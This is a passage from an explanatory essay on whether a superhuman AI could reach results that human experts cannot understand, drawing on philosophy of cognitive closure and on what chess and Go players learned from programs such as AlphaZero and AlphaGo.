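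The story illustrates speed better than duration, because most people in it spend the half a billion years in frozen sleep while a crew of nine runs the Earth.

How much evidence a learner needs depends on the subject. Sotala stresses that practice improves skill only when feedback shows the learner what went wrong. He cites a survey that found that chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts do not. A machine could get feedback in mathematics by testing its own proofs, and in chess by playing against itself. It could study social life from the huge record of conversations online. But physics would probably need new experiments, which would not run faster because the machine thought faster. A machine thinking at 1,000 times human speed would wait the equivalent of 5,000 years for the results of a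 five-year drug trial. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible in mathematics and similar subjects.

Returns to extra thinking may also diminish. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) distinguishes knowledge from the number of publications and concludes that knowledge grows by a steady amount, not exponentially. If that is right, knowledge growth has not sped up to match the enormous growth in research effort. Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns to better learning ability at some point, but sees no reason for that point to be at the human level. Human brains are limited by factors such as the size of the birth canal and the energy that neurons consume, which are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be.

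He also cites a long-running study of gifted young people in the United States. Even within the top 1 per cent of ability, 3 per cent of the highest quarter later had tenure at a leading university, compared with 0.4 per cent of the lowest quarter. But these results concern ability, while premise 2 adds only time and memory.

Diminishing returns would slow the growth of a chain without necessarily stopping it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a chain's length grew with the square root of thinking time. A mind with 1,000 years has the equivalent of 25 forty-year careers, so its longest chain would be five times as long as one career could produce. If an expert could study a single career's chain in a fiftieth of the time it took to produce, this longer chain would take four years to study, instead of the 20 it would take if length grew in proportion to time. The machine would still have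 gone further than any person, but experts could catch up much more easily.

Long isolation also brings a risk of error. If each step in an argument has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. People working alone may miss a false assumption that a colleague would question. A machine could reduce this risk by writing its mathematics in Lean, or by testing a theory on data it hadn't used to build the theory. Yudkowsky's scientists use the second method when they look at only the first 32 rows of a grid and try to predict the other 224. Without either test, more time could take the machine further from the truth.

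Uneven ability would make such errors harder to predict. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for a mind whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us, and they expect AI to combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, even within one subject. For example, changes invisible to people can make an image-recognition program misidentify what a photograph shows. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. But one such mistake in the middle of a long chain of reasoning could invalidate every step after it. Experts might be able to find it without understanding the rest.

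### How today's AI systems learn

Current AI systems learn differently from the learner in premise 2. Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, and a training program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to reduce its errors. Developers usually follow this stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. A child hears far fewer words, perhaps a hundred million by early adolescence, and learns from them while also handling objects and asking questions.

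Current AI models don't have perfect memory. They retain some of what they read in training only vaguely, and further training can damage earlier skills. After training, developers generally keep a model's internal numbers fixed while people use it, so a week of work on a theorem doesn't change the model the way it would change a mathematician. The model can still use its current conversation and any notes it has saved. Thousands of copies can work at the same time, but this increases the total amount of reasoning more easily than it extends a single chain of reasoning.

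Sotala expects at least some of an AI's knowledge to resemble a human expert's, because both need to find the few features of a situation that lead to good decisions. He also expects differences, since engineers design these systems to run efficiently on computers rather than to copy the brain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, calling AI the strangest intelligence we have met because its architecture, environment and goals differ so much from ours.

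Present systems therefore provide only indirect evidence about the argument. If a language model produces a proof that puzzles experts, the proof might depend on a long chain of prerequisites, but it might also use an unusual method or be badly explained. Even if today's models never produce such a proof, a machine that learned as people do, but for far longer and without forgetting, might.

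## Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding in principle

Premise 5 concerns results, if there are any, that a human expert could never understand, however much time they had. It does not cover a machine's result that an expert could learn in 400 years.

### The case that nothing is out of reach

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that has an explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He thinks the claim that our brains lack something else amounts to saying that the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

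Deutsch also thinks that a set of tools can suddenly become universal. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits can express any whole number if each digit's value depends on its place. He believes that human thought made such a jump and that there is no higher level. On this view, an AI that could create explanations would also be a universal explainer and would differ from us only in speed and memory.

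The science-fiction writer Greg Egan reaches a similar view from computing in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), conducted by the philosopher Russell Blackford. Egan compares minds to Turing-complete computers, which can calculate anything that any other computer can, given enough time and storage. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who in 1936 described imaginary machines that follow fixed rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other by reading a description of it and carrying out its steps.

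Egan gives the example of his 1988 Amiga 500, which he could program to do anything his 2008 iMac did, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something similar is true of minds. Aliens a billion years ahead of us might think faster and know more, but he thinks we could understand whatever they told us with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

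Egan also thinks advanced ideas look harder than they are. In a part of the interview that Blackford (2010) posted as *Aurealis interview 2009*, he says that scientists mostly manipulate ideas other people don't know in fairly simple ways, and that plenty of card games have more complex rules.

Turing proved his result about machines, but Egan only suspects that it extends to minds. A reader commenting on the interview pointed out that the chess program Rybka was about 400 Elo points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware. Rybka's advantage was a better program, not extra speed, extra memory or anything supernatural. So Deutsch's two options leave out a third, that another mind might be better organised than ours. He could reply that people can learn better ways of thinking, as a computer can load a new program. But nobody can wipe a brain and start again, and some of its organisation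 may be fixed.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) introduced the term cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* A mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to understand that property or theory. He presumes that monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Introspection reveals our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. When we study the brain from outside, we find tissue and signals but no experiences.

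McGinn adds an argument about bats, which navigate by echolocation. If we had a full theory of how a brain produces experience, we could apply it to a bat's brain and understand what echolocation is like for the bat. He thinks we cannot form a concept of that experience because we have none like it, so we cannot have the theory either. Yet he insists that the property of the brain that produces experience is an ordinary natural one, which only seems miraculous to minds like ours. If this is coherent, Deutsch is wrong to compare every such limit to the supernatural.

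Noam Chomsky divides questions into problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014), he calls the existence of such limits a truism. The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs prevent us from growing wings, and he expects the mind to have similar limits. He says no amount of training would enable a rat to run a prime-number maze, because it lacks the concept of a prime. The essay *Cognitive Capacity* explains that the rat would have to turn at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). The linguist Andrea Moro suggests in *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* that human creativity in using language might be a mystery in this sense.

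But limits on some human abilities do not imply limits on what we can explain. People can't navigate by instinct as ants do, but Chomsky grants that we can sometimes use instruments to navigate as well as they do.

Jerry Fodor (1983) uses "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that built-in constraints limit the problems people can solve, and hence what they can know. He argues that any finite mind has some structure that restricts the thoughts it can have, and he dismisses the idea of an unbounded mind as "just incoherent". If he is right, Deutsch's universal explainers are impossible, but every machine would be bounded too.

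### Replies to the closure argument

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) reviews a book by McGinn and finds its central thesis embarrassing. He accepts that some phenomena might forever defy human understanding, but objects that McGinn judges the unaided brain, which probably couldn't grasp even long division without pencil and paper. Dennett considers language our greatest tool, and he challenges Chomsky and Fodor, who both praised the brain's capacity to handle an infinite number of sentences. If we can understand all the sentences, he asks, can't we understand the ones that best express the solution to a mystery?

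This last reply is weaker than it sounds, because understanding every line of a proof is not the same as seeing why it works.

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) distinguishes two limits that McGinn and Chomsky tend to conflate. People might be unable to form a correct theory of some part of the world, or they might have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn says his head spins when he thinks about consciousness, but this is evidence only of a failure of intuition. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) had argued that we might find the true theory of consciousness and still be baffled by it.

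Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, which mathematicians can describe exactly but probably cannot picture. A cube sliding in a fourth direction traces out a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners at the start and 8 at the end, so the tesseract has 16. The cube's 12 edges also appear twice, and each of its 8 corners traces out a new edge as it moves, so the tesseract has 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Anyone who follows this can work out the five-dimensional case by sliding a tesseract, which gives 32 corners and 80 edges. They understand these shapes whether or not they can picture them, so a result that nobody can visualise need not support premise 5.

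Intuition can also improve. Boudry and colleagues point out that experts in quantum physics often sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why, while beginners have to trust the mathematics. They also imagine alien anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago, who might have concluded that humans would never understand curved space because they had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. Humans have since come to understand it, although their brains have changed little. If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect each advance to take more effort than the last, without any particular step being impossible.

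They say that anyone who declares a question closed to us must show that no combination of tools, including future ones, would help. It is hard to see how McGinn could show this for consciousness. But premise 5 requires only that a machine could find some results beyond our reach, and it can be true even if we cannot identify them. Past successes are limited evidence against the premise, because we have a record only of what people managed to understand.

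Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, considers a more modest limit. Alien scientists might describe the world in a way that we could not understand, even if we could understand every part of the world in our own way. For example, we might be unable to follow their account of gravity but have a good account of our own. Similarly, a machine's explanation could be unintelligible to us even if we could understand its result.

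### The chimpanzee comparison

In Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?*, the blogger Tim Urban develops Rees's comparison by picturing intelligence as a staircase, with chimpanzees below us and perhaps other species or machines above. A chimpanzee cannot build a skyscraper or, Urban says, even understand that people built one. He thinks the best human teachers could spend a million years trying to teach chimpanzees quantum mechanics and still fail, and he sees no reason to suppose that humans have just passed the last such ceiling. But he also finds it plausible that a very clever person could learn anything, given a million years and superintelligent teachers.

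The comparison assumes that the step from humans to a superhuman AI would resemble the step from dogs to humans. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which have fixed limits, while people are like universal computers. A faster computer does not differ from a slower one in the way that a computer differs from an adding machine. It is also unclear which animal is to dogs as dogs are to us, since fish, for example, do not seem to find dogs baffling.

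Dennett replies that the monkey cannot understand the question about electrons, let alone the answer. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit," he writes. People do understand questions about consciousness, and he asks McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand its answer.

In a 1989 article, McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind could notice that solid objects resist pressure and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom. The example is imaginary, so it shows at most that such a limit is possible. McGinn also compares us to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but this doesn't illustrate a permanent limit, because some five-year-olds grow up to understand it.

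There may also be questions that people cannot ask. Dennett's reply does not count against this possibility, since such questions would not baffle us, just as electrons do not baffle a monkey. But the argument about superhuman AI concerns conclusions that experts find puzzling, and to be puzzled they must understand at least part of the AI's output.

### Computing without understanding

Suppose a mathematician receives a complete description of an alien mind, written as simple rules for changing numbers. If the alien's thinking is a computation, Turing's result guarantees that she can work through the rules by hand and, given enough time, write down everything the alien would have thought about a problem, including the answer. Yet she may not understand any of it. If someone asked her to explain the answer or adapt it to a slightly different problem, she could only run the simulation again.

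The mathematician is in the same position as the man in the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. The man knows no Chinese, but answers questions written in Chinese by following a rule book for matching symbols. A common reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. The same could be true of the mathematician and her notebooks, but she still wouldn't understand the ideas herself. Similarly, a very patient chimpanzee might learn to follow the rules for simulating a human physicist without knowing any physics.

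When people think with pencil and paper, they normally understand what they write. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. Einstein read and understood what he had written, and it affected what he thought next. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, describes "externalized deductions", reasoning that computers do for us without the limits of human short-term memory. These can produce correct predictions even if no one understands the reasoning.

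Computing and understanding can come apart in the other direction too. The Ackermann function takes two whole numbers and has three rules:

- A(0, n) = n + 1.
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1), if m is greater than 0.
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)), if both are greater than 0.

Anyone who can add and subtract 1 can apply these rules. For example, A(1, 0) = A(0, 1) = 2, so A(1, 1) = A(0, 2) = 3. But the values soon become enormous. A(4, 1) is 65,533, A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and A(5, 5) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. The calculation is finite, so a person with unlimited time and paper could finish it, but they would probably gain no insight from the result.

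Yet people can understand something about a number that nobody will ever write out. For instance, anyone can work out that the last digit of A(5, 5) is 3. When m is 4 or more, every value of A(m, n) is 3 less than a power of 2 whose exponent is a multiple of 4. A(4, 0) is 2⁴ − 3 = 13, and A(4, 1) is 2¹⁶ − 3. Powers of 2 with such exponents always end in 6, as 16 and 256 do, because they are powers of 16, and multiplying a number that ends in 6 by 16 gives another that ends in 6. Subtracting 3 leaves a last digit of 3.

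Turing completeness therefore shows only that people could carry out every computation, not that they can understand every explanation. Deutsch can say that he means creating explanations, which is more than following rules. But then he needs a reason other than Turing's proof to believe that our ability to explain is universal.

### Finite tasks that nobody could finish

Even following the rules may take too long. Suppose a lock has a row of switches and opens at only one setting. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings to try. A computer that had tested a billion billion settings every second since the Big Bang would not yet have tried every setting of a lock with 119 switches. The task is finite, and in principle a person could do it by hand.

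The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that how long a computation takes matters to philosophy, as well as whether it is possible. This matters for Egan's view because understanding an idea might require us to be patient for longer than the age of the universe and to use a notebook larger than the galaxy. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch himself reserved the word "universal" for machines that do not need impracticably large resources. If universal explainers must meet the same standard, it is not enough to say that tools could supply any missing speed and memory, because the amounts needed might be impracticably large.

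An idea that would take 10⁵⁰ years to teach is within human understanding in principle, but no human expert would live long enough to learn it.

Aaronson nevertheless doubts that superintelligent machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. In a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, he notes that above a certain threshold every computer can simulate every other, though some are slower. He argues that if someone thought 10,000 times faster than we do, we could understand what they did by replaying it in slow motion. This is most convincing if the fast mind works like ours. If it doesn't, we might not understand it even when it is slowed down.

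### What follows if the machine learns as people do

Premise 2 describes a machine that learns the way we do. If such a machine understands some result, it got there in steps, each of which built on what it already knew. A person who learned in the same way, and had the same knowledge at that point, could have taken the same step. If the machine got an idea by luck, a teacher could tell the person the idea. The same is true of every step, so a person with the same time and memory could understand whatever the machine understands.

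The person would also need no more years of thought than the machine did, and fewer with good teaching. She would not need to simulate the machine's circuits by hand or repeat its trial-and-error search. She might need much longer if she had to imitate a mind that learns in a different way.

The same premise that supports a practical gap therefore weakens the case for a gap in principle. A defender of premise 5 could instead assume that the machine learns in a way that people cannot. They could then no longer use the comparison with the specialist and the beginner, which was persuasive because both learn in the same way. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't help, since a chimpanzee and a person learn differently.

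Cognitive closure also doesn't show that an AI could reach insights humans can't follow. If McGinn is right that the human way of forming concepts can never produce a theory of consciousness, a machine that formed concepts the same way would never produce one either.

People differ in how much they learn from the same teaching, so the inference applies only to people who learn as well per hour as the machine does. It doesn't cover machines that learn differently from people, as today's language models do. It also assumes that the person has the same memory as the machine, whereas premise 5 allows the person unlimited notes but not a better brain.

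### Whether memory makes a difference

Forgetting might limit what a person can ever understand. Suppose she learns 1,000 ideas a year and forgets 5 per cent of what she knows each year. Her knowledge grows until she forgets as much as she learns, which happens at 1,000 ÷ 0.05 = 20,000 ideas. After 40 years she knows about 17,000, and another 1,000 years would add fewer than 3,000. A machine that learned at the same rate and forgot nothing would know a million after 1,000 years. If a result required remembering 30,000 ideas at once, she could not understand it however long she studied.

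A mathematician can use notes to relearn what she has forgotten. Few results are likely to require her to keep all the prerequisites in mind at once, since she can use a theorem after forgetting its proof. She can't tell from her notes when an old idea has become relevant, but this matters less when she is learning a result than when she is trying to discover it, because a teacher can point her to the right page. Perfect memory should therefore give the machine a bigger advantage in finding results than in understanding them.

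Notes do not replace everything that memory does. A chess master recognises patterns at a glance, and someone who had to look each one up would play very differently. Similarly, a person who looks up every prerequisite might manage to check each step without seeing how the steps fit together. Sharing the work helps only partly. Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, although the scientific community does. A group could understand a machine's result in the same way, with each member understanding only a piece of it.

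A larger working memory is harder to replace. Harald Striepe, another reader who commented on *Interview with Greg Egan*, objected that understanding a complex relationship requires enough working memory to model its parts at once, and that doing one task after another is not the same. This objection does not apply to the machine described in Premise 2, because the premise holds working memory fixed. But the inference might fail for a machine that could consider far more ideas at once.

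Whether it fails depends on the ideas. Suppose an illness depends on eight genes, each either on or off, giving 256 combinations. If each active gene adds the same amount of risk, one sentence explains them all. If the genes form two groups of four, a person can learn how each group works and remember it as one chunk. If the combinations follow no pattern, a person can only look up each one in a table. A machine could hold the whole table in working memory, but it would have no explanation either. Only a real pattern in which no part made sense without all the others would support premise 5. It is hard to give an example, but that would be true even if many existed, because we could not understand one well enough to offer it.

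Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding may depend on how human minds differ from those of other primates. Some psychologists think the main difference is how much information people can handle, across many kinds of task. Others think that people have a mental language for combining symbols that other primates lack. If greater capacity is why people can understand quantum mechanics and chimpanzees cannot, a further increase might give a machine ideas that we could never learn. If the mental language is the reason, we already have it, and a larger working memory might do little more than let the machine keep in mind what we would have to write down.

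## What experts have learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

Premises 3 and 4 are that a machine could reach results that nobody can put in the experts' terms, and that teaching could not close the gap in time. Chess and Go are good tests of these premises because the programs are clearly better than people, and because researchers can examine players before and after they study the programs' moves. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016.

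### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame tablebase lists every position with a few pieces on the board, along with the result of perfect play and how many moves it takes. Programs build these tables by working backwards from checkmate.

The method is easier to see in a smaller game. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing an empty pile has already lost. A player facing one or two counters can take them all and win. A player facing three must leave one or two, and so loses. A player facing four or five can leave three and win, but a player facing six must leave four or five, and so loses.

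In chess, the program first marks every checkmate as lost for the player whose turn it is. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost one, and as lost if every move leads to a won one. It repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark, and the positions left over are draws.

Ken Thompson, the computer scientist behind Unix, made an early endgame table for king and queen against king and rook. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, he made it to settle a dispute with the chess master David Levy about whether such tables were feasible. ChessBase says the table had 1.9 million positions and a longest win of 61 moves. That figure presumably counts each player's moves separately, since the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves to win the rook. Today's tables cover every position with up to seven pieces. The longest forced mate takes 262 moves with six pieces and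 549 with seven.

The table for the counter game has a short explanation. You win by always leaving a multiple of three counters, because whatever the other player takes, you can take enough to bring the total for the two turns to three. Nobody has found a similar explanation for the 549-move mate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of the 262-move win that a grandmaster understands it no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

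Experts can still check these wins, and they know why each move is right in the sense that the program tried all the alternatives. The program has no further reason that the experts are missing. The tables are therefore a poor example of a machine insight that people cannot follow, unless they contain a pattern that a better mind could find.

### Browne's two games and the human window

Players used to think that a queen beat a rook fairly easily. Thompson gave his table to Belle, his chess machine, and invited strong players at a tournament in New Jersey to try to win with the queen against it. According to ChessBase, they expected no trouble but repeatedly failed.

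One of them was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion. He had to win within 50 moves, because a chess game is drawn if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. He gave up after 45, according to DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*. He then prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, according to Rubery in *MARK RUBERY CHESS*. Both writers date the rematch or the trials to 1978, but ChessBase places them in the early 1980s.

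Browne had learned enough to win, but not to play perfectly, or he would have won much sooner. DavidMMIX points out that Browne's last 16 moves repeat one device, zugzwang, in which a player would be safe if they did not have to move. Rubery shows a set-up for the defender, which the grandmaster John Nunn calls a third-rank defence, and says that most defenders make the win look easy because they don't know how to resist. People have thus found a few usable ideas in a table of 1.9 million positions.

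Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, used the phrase "human window" for the range in which people can follow how a program plays. A program can store the answer to every position, or store almost nothing and calculate far ahead each time, but a person can't do either. Human players combine remembered patterns, the chunks that psychologists studied in chess masters, with a modest amount of calculation. Michie thought that programs would have to strike a similar balance for people to understand them. People can follow the ideas Browne learned from the table, though they can't follow the table itself.

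### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing roughly 44 million games against itself in about nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. A neural network trained on these games judges positions and suggests moves, and a search explores the most promising continuations.

AlphaZero was trained without any human games, yet its network contains many concepts that grandmasters also use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers.

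In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that each one corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's internal representation. One layer of its network turns every position into 16,384 numbers. A direction gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present.

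Researchers looked for difficult ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with ones it rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction in the network's internal activations that scored the preferred continuation higher.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the positions in the preferred line gave (2, 5, 1) while those in the rejected line gave (2, 1, 1). Only the second number differs, so the direction (0, 1, 0) separates the lines, giving the preferred one a score of 5 and the rejected one a score of 1. With thousands of numbers, a computer has to search for the weights v₁, v₂, …. It makes |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible while keeping the preferred line's score higher at every step, which pushes most weights to zero. If a plan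 works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the computer looks for a direction that gives the preferred line the lower score instead.

Many of the resulting directions were useless or represented known ideas, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to a weaker AI. For each concept, they collected positions that illustrated it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. The student improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and 50 rounds of training on a small set improved it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play would have. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

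The second filter tested for novelty. Positions from AlphaZero's games produced slightly more independent directions in the network than positions from grandmasters' games, 8,269 compared with 7,857 in one layer. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the grandmasters'. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

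This measures novelty only indirectly. It shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a grandmaster might know an idea and rarely get the chance to use it.

### What the grandmasters learned

The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first chose a move in each puzzle, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

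| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The published table gives the last player's second score as 7 out of 15, but 16 fits both the number of puzzles per concept and the stated gain of 6 percentage points.)

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 46 per cent, though they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. This is encouraging evidence against premise 4 in chess, because they are some of the strongest players in the world and had only a handful of examples to learn from.

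The experiment was very small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average) of 0.12. This standard error seems too low. Scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and did not change on three. Because scores changed by whole numbers of puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be real, but it is less certain than reported.

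Schut and colleagues also don't describe a control group of grandmasters. Some players might have improved after studying any AlphaZero games, or from doing a dozen hard puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players do this anyway. Puzzles were assigned to rounds at random, so the new ones may also have been easier by chance.

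A more basic limit is that Schut and colleagues selected concepts that another AI could learn from examples, so the experiment could not show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are impossible to teach. The discarded 97.6 per cent cannot be used as an estimate either, since many of them may not have been real concepts.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the ideas. They called some moves clever and others unnatural, and one said a plan was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange,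 and come out ahead.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a good objection to calling this a new concept. Grandmasters already know about provoking weaknesses. They may have missed the move because they did not calculate far enough to see the queen sacrifice that gives the detour much of its point. If so, AlphaZero's advantage in this puzzle was that it searched further, and studying the solution would not enable the player to do the same.

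Schut and colleagues admit that they cannot fully describe the concepts in words. They taught them with examples instead, as chess coaches often do. Premise 3 could therefore be true of these concepts, at least for now, while premise 4 was false.

### Move 37 and human Go since 2016

In March 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the grid than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. The move baffled the commentators, and one wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

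Players had usually avoided pressing down from the fifth line because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. Commentators later explained that AlphaGo had given up this territory for influence over the centre, where the new stone worked well with its other stones. Professionals already knew every idea in this explanation, but they were surprised that the exchange was worth making.

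But it is easy to find reasons for a move after the player has won, so a better test is whether people can use what they learn from such programs to find good moves of their own. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that Go professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each decision, the superhuman program KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations. They measured the quality of a decision by comparing the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after KataGo's best move.

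The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game, and became much better at doing so. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, reducing the difference to less than a tenth of a point.

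The Go players had evidently learned something they could use in new positions, and memorising KataGo's favourite moves cannot easily explain their improvement. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 per cent of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. Being able to use an idea in new positions is part of understanding it, but the records do not show whether the players could explain what they had learned.

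*Computers and chess masters*, a review by Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), reports that players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement than a before-and-after comparison, which cannot prove it. The review also describes a study in which decisions improved by more than half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release in 2017, and the improvement levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

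Two years is a short time to absorb the lessons of a machine that had overturned expert opinion. The levelling off in human improvement is less encouraging, because it may mean that people have learned most of what they can use and that the rest of the machine's advantage lies in calculation they can't copy. The best human Elo rating is below 3,900, compared with 5,185 for the later program AlphaGo Zero. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

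The programs also changed human play less than many people expected. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that the world number one Ke Jie, after losing to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". But when Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, concentrating on the first two moves, he found that the mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018 and then settled down. No major new family of openings appeared, and the changes in the early twentieth century had been far bigger.

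Beheim's measure is coarse and would miss most of the new ways to continue a game, such as the early corner invasions that players adopted from the programs. Even so, AlphaGo Zero largely agreed with human openings, although it learned without human games and might have shown that those openings were all wrong. Beheim suggests that AlphaGo's play was not necessarily revolutionary to players in 2016, but would have been to players in 1916 and would have looked totally alien to those in feudal Japan.

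AlphaGo's moves would have been more puzzling to experts who knew less about Go. Modern professionals had inherited centuries of other people's discoveries. They found the moves surprising but could learn from them because they were not very far behind AlphaGo in ideas, even if they were far behind in strength. A program with ideas a few centuries ahead of theirs might have been much harder to learn from.

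### Patterns and search

The forum writer Davidmanheim distinguishes between exhaustive search and the kind of judgement behind move 37. An endgame table is built by trying every possibility, but AlphaGo, which played move 37, could not do this because even the first seven moves of Go allow about 94 quadrillion different games. It had to rely on learned patterns to decide which moves were worth exploring.

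A pattern that a program has learned may be easier to teach than the results of its search. The pattern applies to many positions, so a person who studies a few good examples may be able to recognise it in others. The results of a search may have nothing in common except that they work. If so, a student who is shown the winning line in one position will have to start again in the next.

Both parts of this are uncertain. A network's judgement might depend on thousands of weak clues that no set of examples would convey. A table that looks patternless may also have a simple rule that nobody has noticed. The table for the counter game would look patternless to someone who had not thought of dividing by three. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that today's programs may just be bad at writing textbooks about endgames.

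AlphaZero also mixes the two, as the puzzle with the bishop shows. You can explain the plan in a sentence, but whether it works depends on details you can only find by calculating. The same queen sacrifice loses if the pawn is on its original square. A grandmaster might understand the plan and still have to trust AlphaZero about when to use it.

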